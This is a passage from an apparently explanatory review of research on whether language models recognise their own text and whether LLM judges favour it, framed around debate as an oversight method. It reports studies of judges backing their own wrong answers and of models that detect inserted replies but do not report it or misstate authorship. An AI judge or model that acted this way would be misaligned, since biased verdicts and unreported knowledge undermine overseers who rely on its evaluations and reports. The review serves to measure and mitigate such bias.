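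G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to "think of a food", started its answer with the prefill "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had written the beginning. The model often noticed the prefill. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a question about haggis, it stopped noticing, even if they made the swap after it had finished its answer. The part of the swap that involved surprise didn't affect the verdict, and the rest produced the whole effect. So the model judged the prefill by comparing the answer with its plan, while its entropy depended on surprise.

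This kind of check won't help a debater recognize a copy, because it needs a record of what the model had planned to say, and an opponent's plans are in a different conversation.

The best evidence that models represent text as "mine" comes from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), but it doesn't show that they recognize their own style. The study placed identical text in the assistant's, the user's or the system's part of a conversation, so style couldn't play any role. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of those 13 models could also identify that version as their own writing, and none of the other 12 could.

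Li and colleagues then edited a few directions in each layer so that the model's own message looked internally like the user's. The claims of authorship disappeared in all six models they edited. They also tested a guessing game in which nobody asked about authorship, but the right move depended on who had said they were choosing the secret number. Editing the model's internal representation of that announcement could change which role the model played.

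In these experiments, "mine" means "in the assistant's part of the conversation", whoever wrote the text. Whether a model claims a message can also depend on formatting. When the researchers removed an empty reasoning section that the chat format adds to replies by Qwen3.8-27B, the probability that the model claimed its own message dropped from 0.79 to 0.10, unless it could reason first. In a debate, a copy's speeches would usually arrive in the user's part, so this mechanism would mark them as someone else's. To recognize the copy, a debater would have to infer from style or predictability that text marked as another's came from a model like itself.

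### Why a model may react without reporting it

Activations often contain more information about authorship than a model's answers do. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read one- or two-sentence news summaries. Given one summary by the model and one by a person, the classifier would pick out the model's about 99% of the time. Perplexity did no better than chance unless the model was also given the original article. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model itself uses this information.

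Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tried to close this gap. They showed three small models one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. All three averaged below 50% accuracy, yet each model's activations for its own texts differed from those for texts by people and other models. They used labeled examples to find the main directions in the activations for each group, checked which group a new text fit better, and then shifted the model's activations toward the matching answer. Average accuracy rose from 39.4% to 83.25% for Qwen, from 48.7% to 66.19% for Llama, and from 48.8% to 88.01% for a DeepSeek model.

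These gains overstate what the models learned to do, because the researchers' classifier decides who wrote the text and the final step makes the model repeat that decision. Results also depended on who wrote the other text. Qwen reached 99.5% against human text but only 65.7% against Llama's, and a comparison with another model's text is closer to what a debater faces.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost when a model turns its activations into word probabilities, but a yes-or-no answer needs very little information. It seems more likely that the models never learned to connect the relevant activations with the right answer. Laubrock found support for this in a study of a related question, *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether six models could tell if German texts were by a person or an AI. Classifiers could tell from the activations, but the models'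 answers were poor and often backwards, and on average post-training made them worse. In two models, Laubrock swapped activations between versions from before and after a stage of training. From the middle layers on, the change in the answers came from activations at the question after the text, not from those at the text, so training had mostly changed how the models used what they had read.

The same problem appears in much stronger models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote casual group-chat messages for Laubrock, and later labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written. Opus's confidence ratings still tended to separate the AI messages from the human ones, so its labels left out information it had.

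A model can also act on a difference between its own text and inserted text without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about small preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted an earlier reply arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice but, when asked, said the inserted reply was its own. It identified the insertion and still went along with it in only 4%. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to say it wasn't theirs, but had little effect on whether they went back to their own choice. That depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their preference, so going back may reflect a stable preference rather than recognition.

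When Wang and colleagues had models continue conversations that contained replaced replies, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement without being asked. Most debaters would probably not mention recognizing a copy in an opponent's speeches either, so reading what they say would be a poor way to find out whether they had.

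## How much judges favor their own text once quality is controlled

How often a judge picks its own answers is weak evidence of bias, because the right rate depends on how often those answers are better. A judge that picks its own answers 80% of the time undervalues them if they are better 90% of the time, and one that picks its own 50% of the time overvalues them if they are better only 10% of the time.

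To measure self-preference, researchers need a separate assessment of which text is better. They have used human ratings, answer keys and panels of other models. Even a perfect assessment doesn't remove the effect of errors the judge tends to miss.

### Human ratings

Panickssery and colleagues described self-preference using human annotators as the standard for whether two texts are equally good. Human annotation is expensive because every new model needs new ratings. People also disagree about quality, and they may use a scale differently from a model. Suppose a model gives nearly every text a nine and people give the same texts a seven. The model rates its own text two points higher than people do, but it is lenient rather than favoring itself, because it rates everyone else's text two points higher too.

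### Questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers, so that measuring quality didn't depend on opinion. The questions were 500 math problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a knowledge test called MMLU, and a set of programming tasks checked by running the code. Eleven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Sharing opponents makes the judges comparable, because a judge that faced only weak opponents would more often be right to choose itself.

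Cases where exactly one of the two answers is right show whether a judge's preference for its own answer is justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in such cases on math problems, that answer was right about 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. Much of strong models' self-preference is therefore justified.

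Harmful self-preference here means how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these cases in math and 73% on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30% and 48%. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they tended to favor their own more often when they were wrong.

These rates don't show that a judge backed an answer because the answer was its own. A model that believes the answer is 12 will write 12 and also accept 12 from anyone else. The rates also depended heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B always picked its own wrong answer over a right one from the smallest Llama, but did so only 21% of the time against GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have explained its answers more convincingly.

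### Panels of neutral judges

Most text has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each judge's choices with those of a panel made up of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It does this for open-ended requests, translations from German and questions that test truthfulness. In the main tests, no judge belonged to the same model family as a panel member. A judge's bias score is the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which the panel picks them.

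Qwen2.5-72B undervalued its own answers by about two points relative to the panel. It picked them over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked them 54.5% of the time. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked slightly biased toward itself, because Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time when judging the same pairs.

The researchers assume that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better that answer is, b is the judge's bias, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The score then estimates

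σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same bias gives a smaller score when one answer is much better than the other. With b = 0.5, the score is 12 points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 2 points if the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a score of only 0.6 points, but the panel picked its answers 92.4% of the time, so bias could not have raised the score much.

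To check the panel, human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The annotators preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time, but they agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. The panel is therefore better at estimating overall rates than at judging any one pair.

Larger models had lower scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Style also seemed to matter. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the score for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 18.7 points to 7.2. Splitting the score into its parts reveals another possible explanation for the finding about size.

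### Adjusting for how each judge uses the scale

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, went back to human ratings and used regression to correct for lenient and strict judges. Nine models answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the nine models rated the same answers. Leaving out a term for differences between the six qualities, the regression is

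judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The term a measures how lenient the judge is, and β measures how closely it follows the human scores. Self-preference is γ, the extra score the judge gives its own answer over one from outside its family that people rated the same. In the researchers' example, a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score the judge's answer and one from outside its family at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

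GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no effect. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than people's ratings would predict, mainly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so the effects could change which of them ranks higher.

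Controlling for answer length barely changed the estimates, and replacing the human scores with scores from other model families gave similar results. The human ratings are the weakest part. Most answers got high marks, and the annotators' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If GPT-4o's answers had real strengths that the annotators missed, the regression would count the higher scores GPT-4o gave for those strengths as self-preference.

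### Splitting the bias into two errors

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, worked out what a comparison with an outside standard measures. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer in those cases. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP), the harmful kind, is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

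Overall, the judge picks its own answer with an average probability of Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. A perfect judge would pick it with an average probability of Acc. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is credit that the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is credit that it fails to give them when they are better. Suppose Acc is 0.7, ILSP is 0.5 and LSP is 0.9:

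(0.3 × 0.5) − (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08

This judge picks its own answers 78% of the time, though they are better only 70% of the time. It sometimes picks its own worse answers and sometimes rejects its own better ones. These errors partly cancel, so a low bias doesn't mean that the judge is accurate. If LSP were 0.79 instead of 0.9, the bias would be almost zero, but the judge would still pick its own answer in half the cases where it was worse.

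The formula also shows how guessing can look like bias. For a judge that flips a coin, ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, so the bias is 0.5 − Acc. A model that guesses will therefore seem to favor itself if it is weak and to be biased against itself if it is strong. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, flipping a coin gives it a bias of 42 points, almost exactly the score that Chen, Wang and colleagues reported for the smallest Qwen model.

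ILSP alone doesn't solve this, since a coin-flipping judge would still have an ILSP of 50%. A judge might also have an ILSP well above 50% because it judges the wrong answer to be correct. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers need to measure how the same judge treats wrong answers it didn't write.

### Another model's wrong answer as the baseline

Roytburg and colleagues took each question on which the judge's answer had lost to an opponent's, and found answers by other models that had also lost to that opponent. They had the judge compare each of these with the opponent's better answer, then subtracted:

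excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

Suppose a judge gets a history question wrong. When grading, it prefers its own answer to GPT-4o's correct one with probability 0.7, and prefers another model's wrong answer to the same correct one with probability 0.6. Most of the 0.7 reflects the judge's poor knowledge of history, and only the excess of 0.1 could be self-preference. When several other models had also failed the question, the researchers averaged the probabilities for their answers.

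They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues, Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only about 10% of the measured harmful self-preference exceeded the baseline. The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) | Cases |
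|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
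| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model picked the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. Random guessing would produce the same rate, and probably explains the model's large bias score in the earlier study.

The share of the effect that is real varies by judge, though the average is 10%. Gemma 2 9B kept about half of its measured effect on open-ended requests, and Qwen2.5-72B kept almost a third on MMLU. An equal-weight average of the results outside news summaries gives the same 10%. In that average, a judge with 20 cases counts as much as one with 2,000, and results below zero offset those above it.

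Self-preference stayed above zero by more than chance would explain in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, and fell to zero or below in 21. It remained in all six results for translation and truthfulness, and in five of eight for open-ended requests. It also remained for seven of eleven judges on MMLU, seven of eleven on code, and only two of eleven on math. On reading comprehension, only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, still showed it.

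None of the four results for news summaries persisted once quality was controlled, although Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference in GPT-4 on this material. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, because the comparison summaries came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) and may have lost by smaller margins than GPT-4's did. The test also relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, and it left out pairs in which GPT-4's own summary was better.

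The judges' uncertainty fits the explanation that they struggled with the questions. Judges that were unsure when comparing their own worse answers were usually about as unsure when comparing other models' worse answers (correlation 0.85). This doesn't rule out favoritism, because a judge can be equally unsure about two texts and still lean toward one of them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B in math, the rate fell from 71% to 56% with step-by-step reasoning. The rate was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length, but that model was judging its own answers, which contained different mistakes.

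The benefits of reasoning are less consistent when measured against the baseline. With reasoning, the excess over the baseline was lower on MMLU for all five judges that Roytburg and colleagues retested, but higher in math for three of them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the math excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Those two figures come from 28 and 122 cases, so the increase may be partly due to different questions.

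In a debate, the judge's own mistaken beliefs, whose effect the baseline removes, may matter more than the self-preference that remains. A judge that believes a wrong answer is likely to side with whichever debater defends it. If the judge and both debaters are copies of one model, any preference the judge has for its own text applies to both sides. Self-preference would tilt the verdict mainly when only one debater is a copy of the judge or comes from its family.

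### Are the comparison answers equally bad?

The baseline works only if the other models' answers are about as good as the judge's own. Both answers lost to the same opponent, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges with higher win rates also had comparison models with higher win rates (a correlation of 0.85), so the matching roughly balanced ability. Leaving out comparison models from the judge's own family changed the average excess by only about 0.3 points.

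They also repeated the math, code and MMLU tests with two stricter sets of comparison answers. One contained only answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, but with different wording or reasoning. The other contained only answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

For four of the eleven judges, the average excess changes sign under at least one of the stricter sets, although Roytburg and colleagues describe the results as consistent. Only Qwen2.5-72B's excess stays clearly above zero with every set. Averaged over the three tasks, it is 12.8 points with all comparison answers and 7.9 with either stricter set.

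Using only the closest models lowers the excess from 11.6 points to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. This is probably because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than a weak model's. A judge could then prefer its own wrong answer because that answer is better reasoned, and the original comparison would count this as self-preference.

### Do stronger models favor themselves less?

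The baseline reverses the earlier finding that larger models are less biased. For open-ended requests, Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and votes that Chen, Wang and colleagues released. The excess was slightly below zero for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. On MMLU it rose steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Larger models make more convincing mistakes, which may account for some of this increase, but the data don't support the idea that size makes a judge fairer to others.

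Judges' preference for their own text shows no clear pattern across model families. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 100 open-ended requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. This scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human ratings.

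Each judge compared its own answers with equally good answers by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often the judge picked its own answer both times. They then had it compare pairs of other models' answers, chose one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. They measured bias as the first rate minus the second.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2% and a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight clearly favored their own answers, nine clearly favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

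Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill as a judge predicted its bias. Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four favored other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 were equally good at picking the better answer, but one had a bias of +0.226 and the other +0.024.

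This method would pass the most important part of the test that Roytburg and colleagues set, because a judge that guesses will pick its own answers and other models' answers at the same rate and so show no bias. Llama 3.2 3B nearly always changed its verdict when the order changed, so both rates were 0.7% and its bias was about zero.

The method compares only answers of roughly equal quality, so it can't measure how often a judge favors its own answer when that answer is worse. Its baseline also doesn't keep the opponent's answer fixed while replacing the judge's answer with another model's. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3 70B appears biased against itself here (−0.151) but strongly in favor of itself in the MMLU results, although the tasks also differ.

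The quality matching is also rough. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though the sample was chosen to be difficult. If a judge's answers are slightly better than their scores suggest, the judge's justified preference for them will count as bias.

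Subtracting the baseline is unlikely to remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. They define the baseline so that each pair of other models' answers enters it twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge makes the same choice in both orders, exactly one of the two targets wins. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers.

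A judge that likes the style it writes in would appear to favor itself even if it didn't recognize its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline doesn't rule this out either, since another model's wrong answer may be written in a style that the judge likes less. To find out whether recognition causes the remaining preference, researchers have to change a model's ability to recognize its own text, for example by fine-tuning, and see whether its preference changes too.

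## Experiments on whether recognition causes preference

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favor their own text because they recognize it. A correlation between recognition and preference isn't enough to show this, because other explanations predict the same correlation. A model may first decide which text is better and then claim that text as its own, as Davidson and colleagues' results suggest. Or a familiar style, a conclusion the model agrees with, or some other factor may lead it both to prefer a text and to claim it.

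Researchers have tested whether recognition causes preference by training models to recognize their own text better, telling judges who wrote a text, and altering texts to make them harder to recognize. If it does, preference should change in each case.

The hypothesis that recognition causes preference can mean either that models better at recognizing their own text show stronger self-preference overall, or that a model prefers a particular text because it recognized that text. Panickssery and colleagues argue for the first and leave the second open.

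### Training models to recognize their text

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles from one of two news collections, XSum or CNN/DailyMail. For each article, the model saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and learned to answer with the number of its own. They then tested it on the other 500 articles from that collection and on the second collection, where the format differed because XSum summaries are a single sentence and CNN/DailyMail summaries are three or four short highlights.

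For GPT-3.5, preference rose almost exactly as much as recognition. In this table, 0.5 means no recognition or no preference:

| What GPT-3.5 learned | Recognition (XSum) | Preference (XSum) | Recognition (CNN) | Preference (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| To recognize its XSum summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| To recognize its CNN summaries | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
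| To pick the longer CNN summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| To pick the CNN summary with more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| To pick the more readable CNN summary | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Training on either collection also raised the recognition and preference scores on the other. Training on only ten XSum examples raised recognition on XSum to 0.67 and preference to 0.66.

Llama 2 fits the pattern less well. Panickssery and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after training, but Llama 2's recognition scores in their tables range from 0.45 to 0.79. These scores measure average confidence rather than accuracy, but even on the pairs where Llama 2 chose the same summary regardless of the order they were shown in, it was right at most 89% of the time. Its recognition and preference scores also differed by up to 0.27, compared with at most 0.1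 for GPT-3.5.

The last three rows of the table are controls. Fine-tuning on any task might raise self-preference, so the researchers also trained models to compare length, vowel counts and readability. These models fell on the same straight line as the others, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis.

The controls also suggest another explanation. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score fell to 0.17. A model that could not recognize its own text would score 0.5, so GPT-3.5 was consistently choosing the other summary, presumably because its own was usually shorter. It made nearly the same choices when asked which summary it preferred, so it seems to have kept picking the longer one whatever the question was.

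The recognition and preference prompts are nearly identical, except that one asks which summary "you wrote" and the other which "you prefer". The answer to both is "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick summaries in its own style when asked about authorship may go on picking them when asked about quality. Its measured preference for its own summaries would then rise along with recognition, even if it did not favor them because they were its own.

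The researchers also checked whether the fine-tuned models had started to write better summaries, which would justify a stronger preference. Some had become much worse and wrote summaries containing only the digits 1 and 2. For the rest, judges gave the new summaries an average preference score of 0.46 against the original model's, so they were slightly worse if anything. This rules out better writing as the cause, but a model could still be claiming whichever text it already prefers as its own.

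Results for individual pairs of summaries are less clear. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings agree, to compare a model's confidence that it wrote a summary with its confidence that the summary was better. For GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning, τ was 0.41 on XSum. If there are no ties, this means that for two randomly chosen pairs, the pair with the higher recognition score also had the higher preference score about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning on XSum raised τ to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

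Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it. They wrote that a proof would need tools for tracing a model's internal workings that didn't yet exist. They also pointed out that some controls are hard to interpret. If a model recognizes its text by its wordiness, then training it to detect wordiness should raise both recognition and preference. Wordiness would then be the means of recognition, not a rival explanation. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any feature that affects both scores could count as a means of recognition.

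Roytburg and colleagues found that untrained models seem to favor their own summaries mostly because they judge hard cases poorly, but training could still give models a real bias. St. Amand and colleagues tested this in 2026 with newer models and a judging task less like the training. They trained GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.0 30B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognize their own text, then had them rank several models' answers to 805 everyday requests. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training, but picked them more often in simpler tests of preference.

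They also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. When they trained Qwen to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The researchers argue that if preference depended only on style, teaching a model to claim another's text shouldn't change which text it prefers.

This is better evidence than the 2024 result, because the habit of answering "1" or "2" doesn't carry over directly to ranking a list. But GPT-OSS may have learned only to pick out Qwen's style and treat it as the right answer. To test this, researchers could train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If its ranking of Qwen's answers rose just as much, the rise would not depend on GPT-OSS identifying the answers as its own.

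### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Panickssery and colleagues changed the apparent authorship of summaries without training the judge. They put the name of the model or "human" after each summary, and in some tests they swapped the two labels. On XSum, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favored the summaries labeled as its own. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own summaries when the labels were swapped (0.89, against 0.94 with correct labels). Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset.

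When a label names a model, the judge may also be influenced by that model's reputation. GPT-4 may have favored summaries labeled "GPT-4" because its training data described GPT-4 as a strong model, and any judge trained on the same descriptions might do the same. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of story ingredients by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

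They matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about the same without labels, to within 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Each of the ten judges got 40 such pairs and scored every selection under both labels, three times each. The average scores were:

| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
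| Selection by another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label on another model's selection raised its score by 0.43 points, from 4.48 to 4.91. When the label was held constant, the true author made a difference of only 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers had chosen pairs that each judge already scored equally, so this small difference mainly confirms that the matching worked and is little evidence of whether authorship matters.

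Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and lower scores to selections labeled as another model's, than to unlabeled selections. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, but the drop was larger for selections labeled as another model's.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same ten models and rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 to even out their style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered scores for feasibility by about 0.1. Whether the label raises or lowers a score can therefore depend on what the judge is grading.

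These results show that telling a judge "this is yours" about a text can raise the score the judge gives it, but not that judges reach that belief without being told. Chae and colleagues suggest that they found no self-preference without labels because each model's pattern of choices was too weak for the judges to recognize. If so, their results are consistent with recognition causing preference, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

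Real names can also reduce self-preference, which fell slightly when Ansari and colleagues showed their medical judges which model had written each answer. A judge may not identify its current version's name as its own, or it may suppress its preference when it sees its own name, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The researchers describe the preference they measured without names as an affinity for a model's own output, not as recognition.

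### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make a judge's own text harder for it to recognize. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of about 4,200 words and wrote a short explanation for each answer. Five models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

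Judges were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they also claimed to have written them (a correlation of 0.63). The correlation alone doesn't show whether recognition causes the preference, so the researchers changed the text.

Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The idea came from methods for detecting machine-written text, which rely on small changes tending to raise perplexity more in a model's own text than in other text. If a judge recognizes its own writing by similar signals, two synonyms might be enough to disrupt them.

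Across the five judges, both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The results for four more judges came with exact figures:

| Judge | Picks the rival's right answer, before | After | Recognizes its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
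| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms might have made the explanations worse, which would also make judges less likely to pick them. To check this, the researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges' preferences changed much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the change, with five judgments for each, and showed no clear preference for either version.

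Swapping in two synonyms can therefore make a judge less likely to prefer its own wrong answer. The evidence that this happens because the judge no longer recognizes the answer is much weaker. Mistral Small improved the most, but it recognized its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the swap, and that rate fell by about one percentage point. This comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover all pairs, while the preference figures cover only the harmful cases.

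A smaller experiment with computer code measured recognition and preference on the same harmful cases. After another model rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's faulty code in a different style, Llama picked GPT-3.5's correct solution 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. Its recognition of its own code barely changed, going from 13.6% to 14.3%. Against Mistral 7B, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50% and its recognition stayed at 12.5%. The percentages suggest only about 20 cases for GPT-3.5 and fewer for Mistral, so either result could be chance. If the results hold up, recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's preference for its own code fell while its recognition stayed about the same.

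Swapping in synonyms could also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is right. But six of the nine judges became more accurate overall, with Llama 3.1 8B gaining 5.4 percentage points, and Mahbub and Feng conclude that the change preserves justified self-preference. The other three judges became less accurate. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five, lost the most, 2.8 points. Its own answers beat its rivals' 66% of the time, so it had more correct verdicts that synonyms could reverse.

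### Rewriting the rival's answer

If judges recognize their own answers by style, giving both answers the same style should make recognition harder. Mahbub and Feng therefore had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer. They expected recognition and harmful self-preference to fall further, but both increased.

They attribute this to shared belief. Once both answers sound alike, they differ mainly in their conclusions, and the judge picks the answer whose conclusion matches its own. It also identifies that answer as the one it wrote, which is a reasonable guess, because if the judge's own choice is B, the answer it wrote probably argues for B.

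The increase in recognition is also a problem for the hypothesis. Both texts now contain the judge's wording, so the judge can't use wording to identify its original answer, yet its recognition score rose. A high score can evidently reflect agreement with a text, which also leads a judge to prefer that text. Recognition and preference would then rise together without one causing the other.

Paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's answer. A judge that believes the answer is wrong might explain it badly, even when told to keep the meaning. The checks with other judges and human annotators covered only the synonym experiment, so they don't rule this out.

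Mahbub and Feng compare the effects of style and belief by putting the two in conflict. Suppose the judge chose option B, which is wrong, and its rival chose C, which is right. The judge then sees B with an explanation written by the rival, and C with one that it wrote itself. Its belief about the answer has the stronger effect if it stays with B, and the style of the explanation does if it switches to C.

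The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose C. The two weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, became more likely to stay with the wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models prefer text they wrote even when it contradicts their original choice.

The judges may simply have chosen the better argument. Strong models write more convincing explanations than weak ones, so C got a better explanation when a strong judge wrote it, and B got a better one when a weak judge's stronger rival wrote it. This would produce both results even if no judge recognized its own writing. When the researchers later looked only at pairs in which strong models had written both explanations, the stronger judges still switched, but less often, so the quality of the explanations probably accounts for part of the effect.

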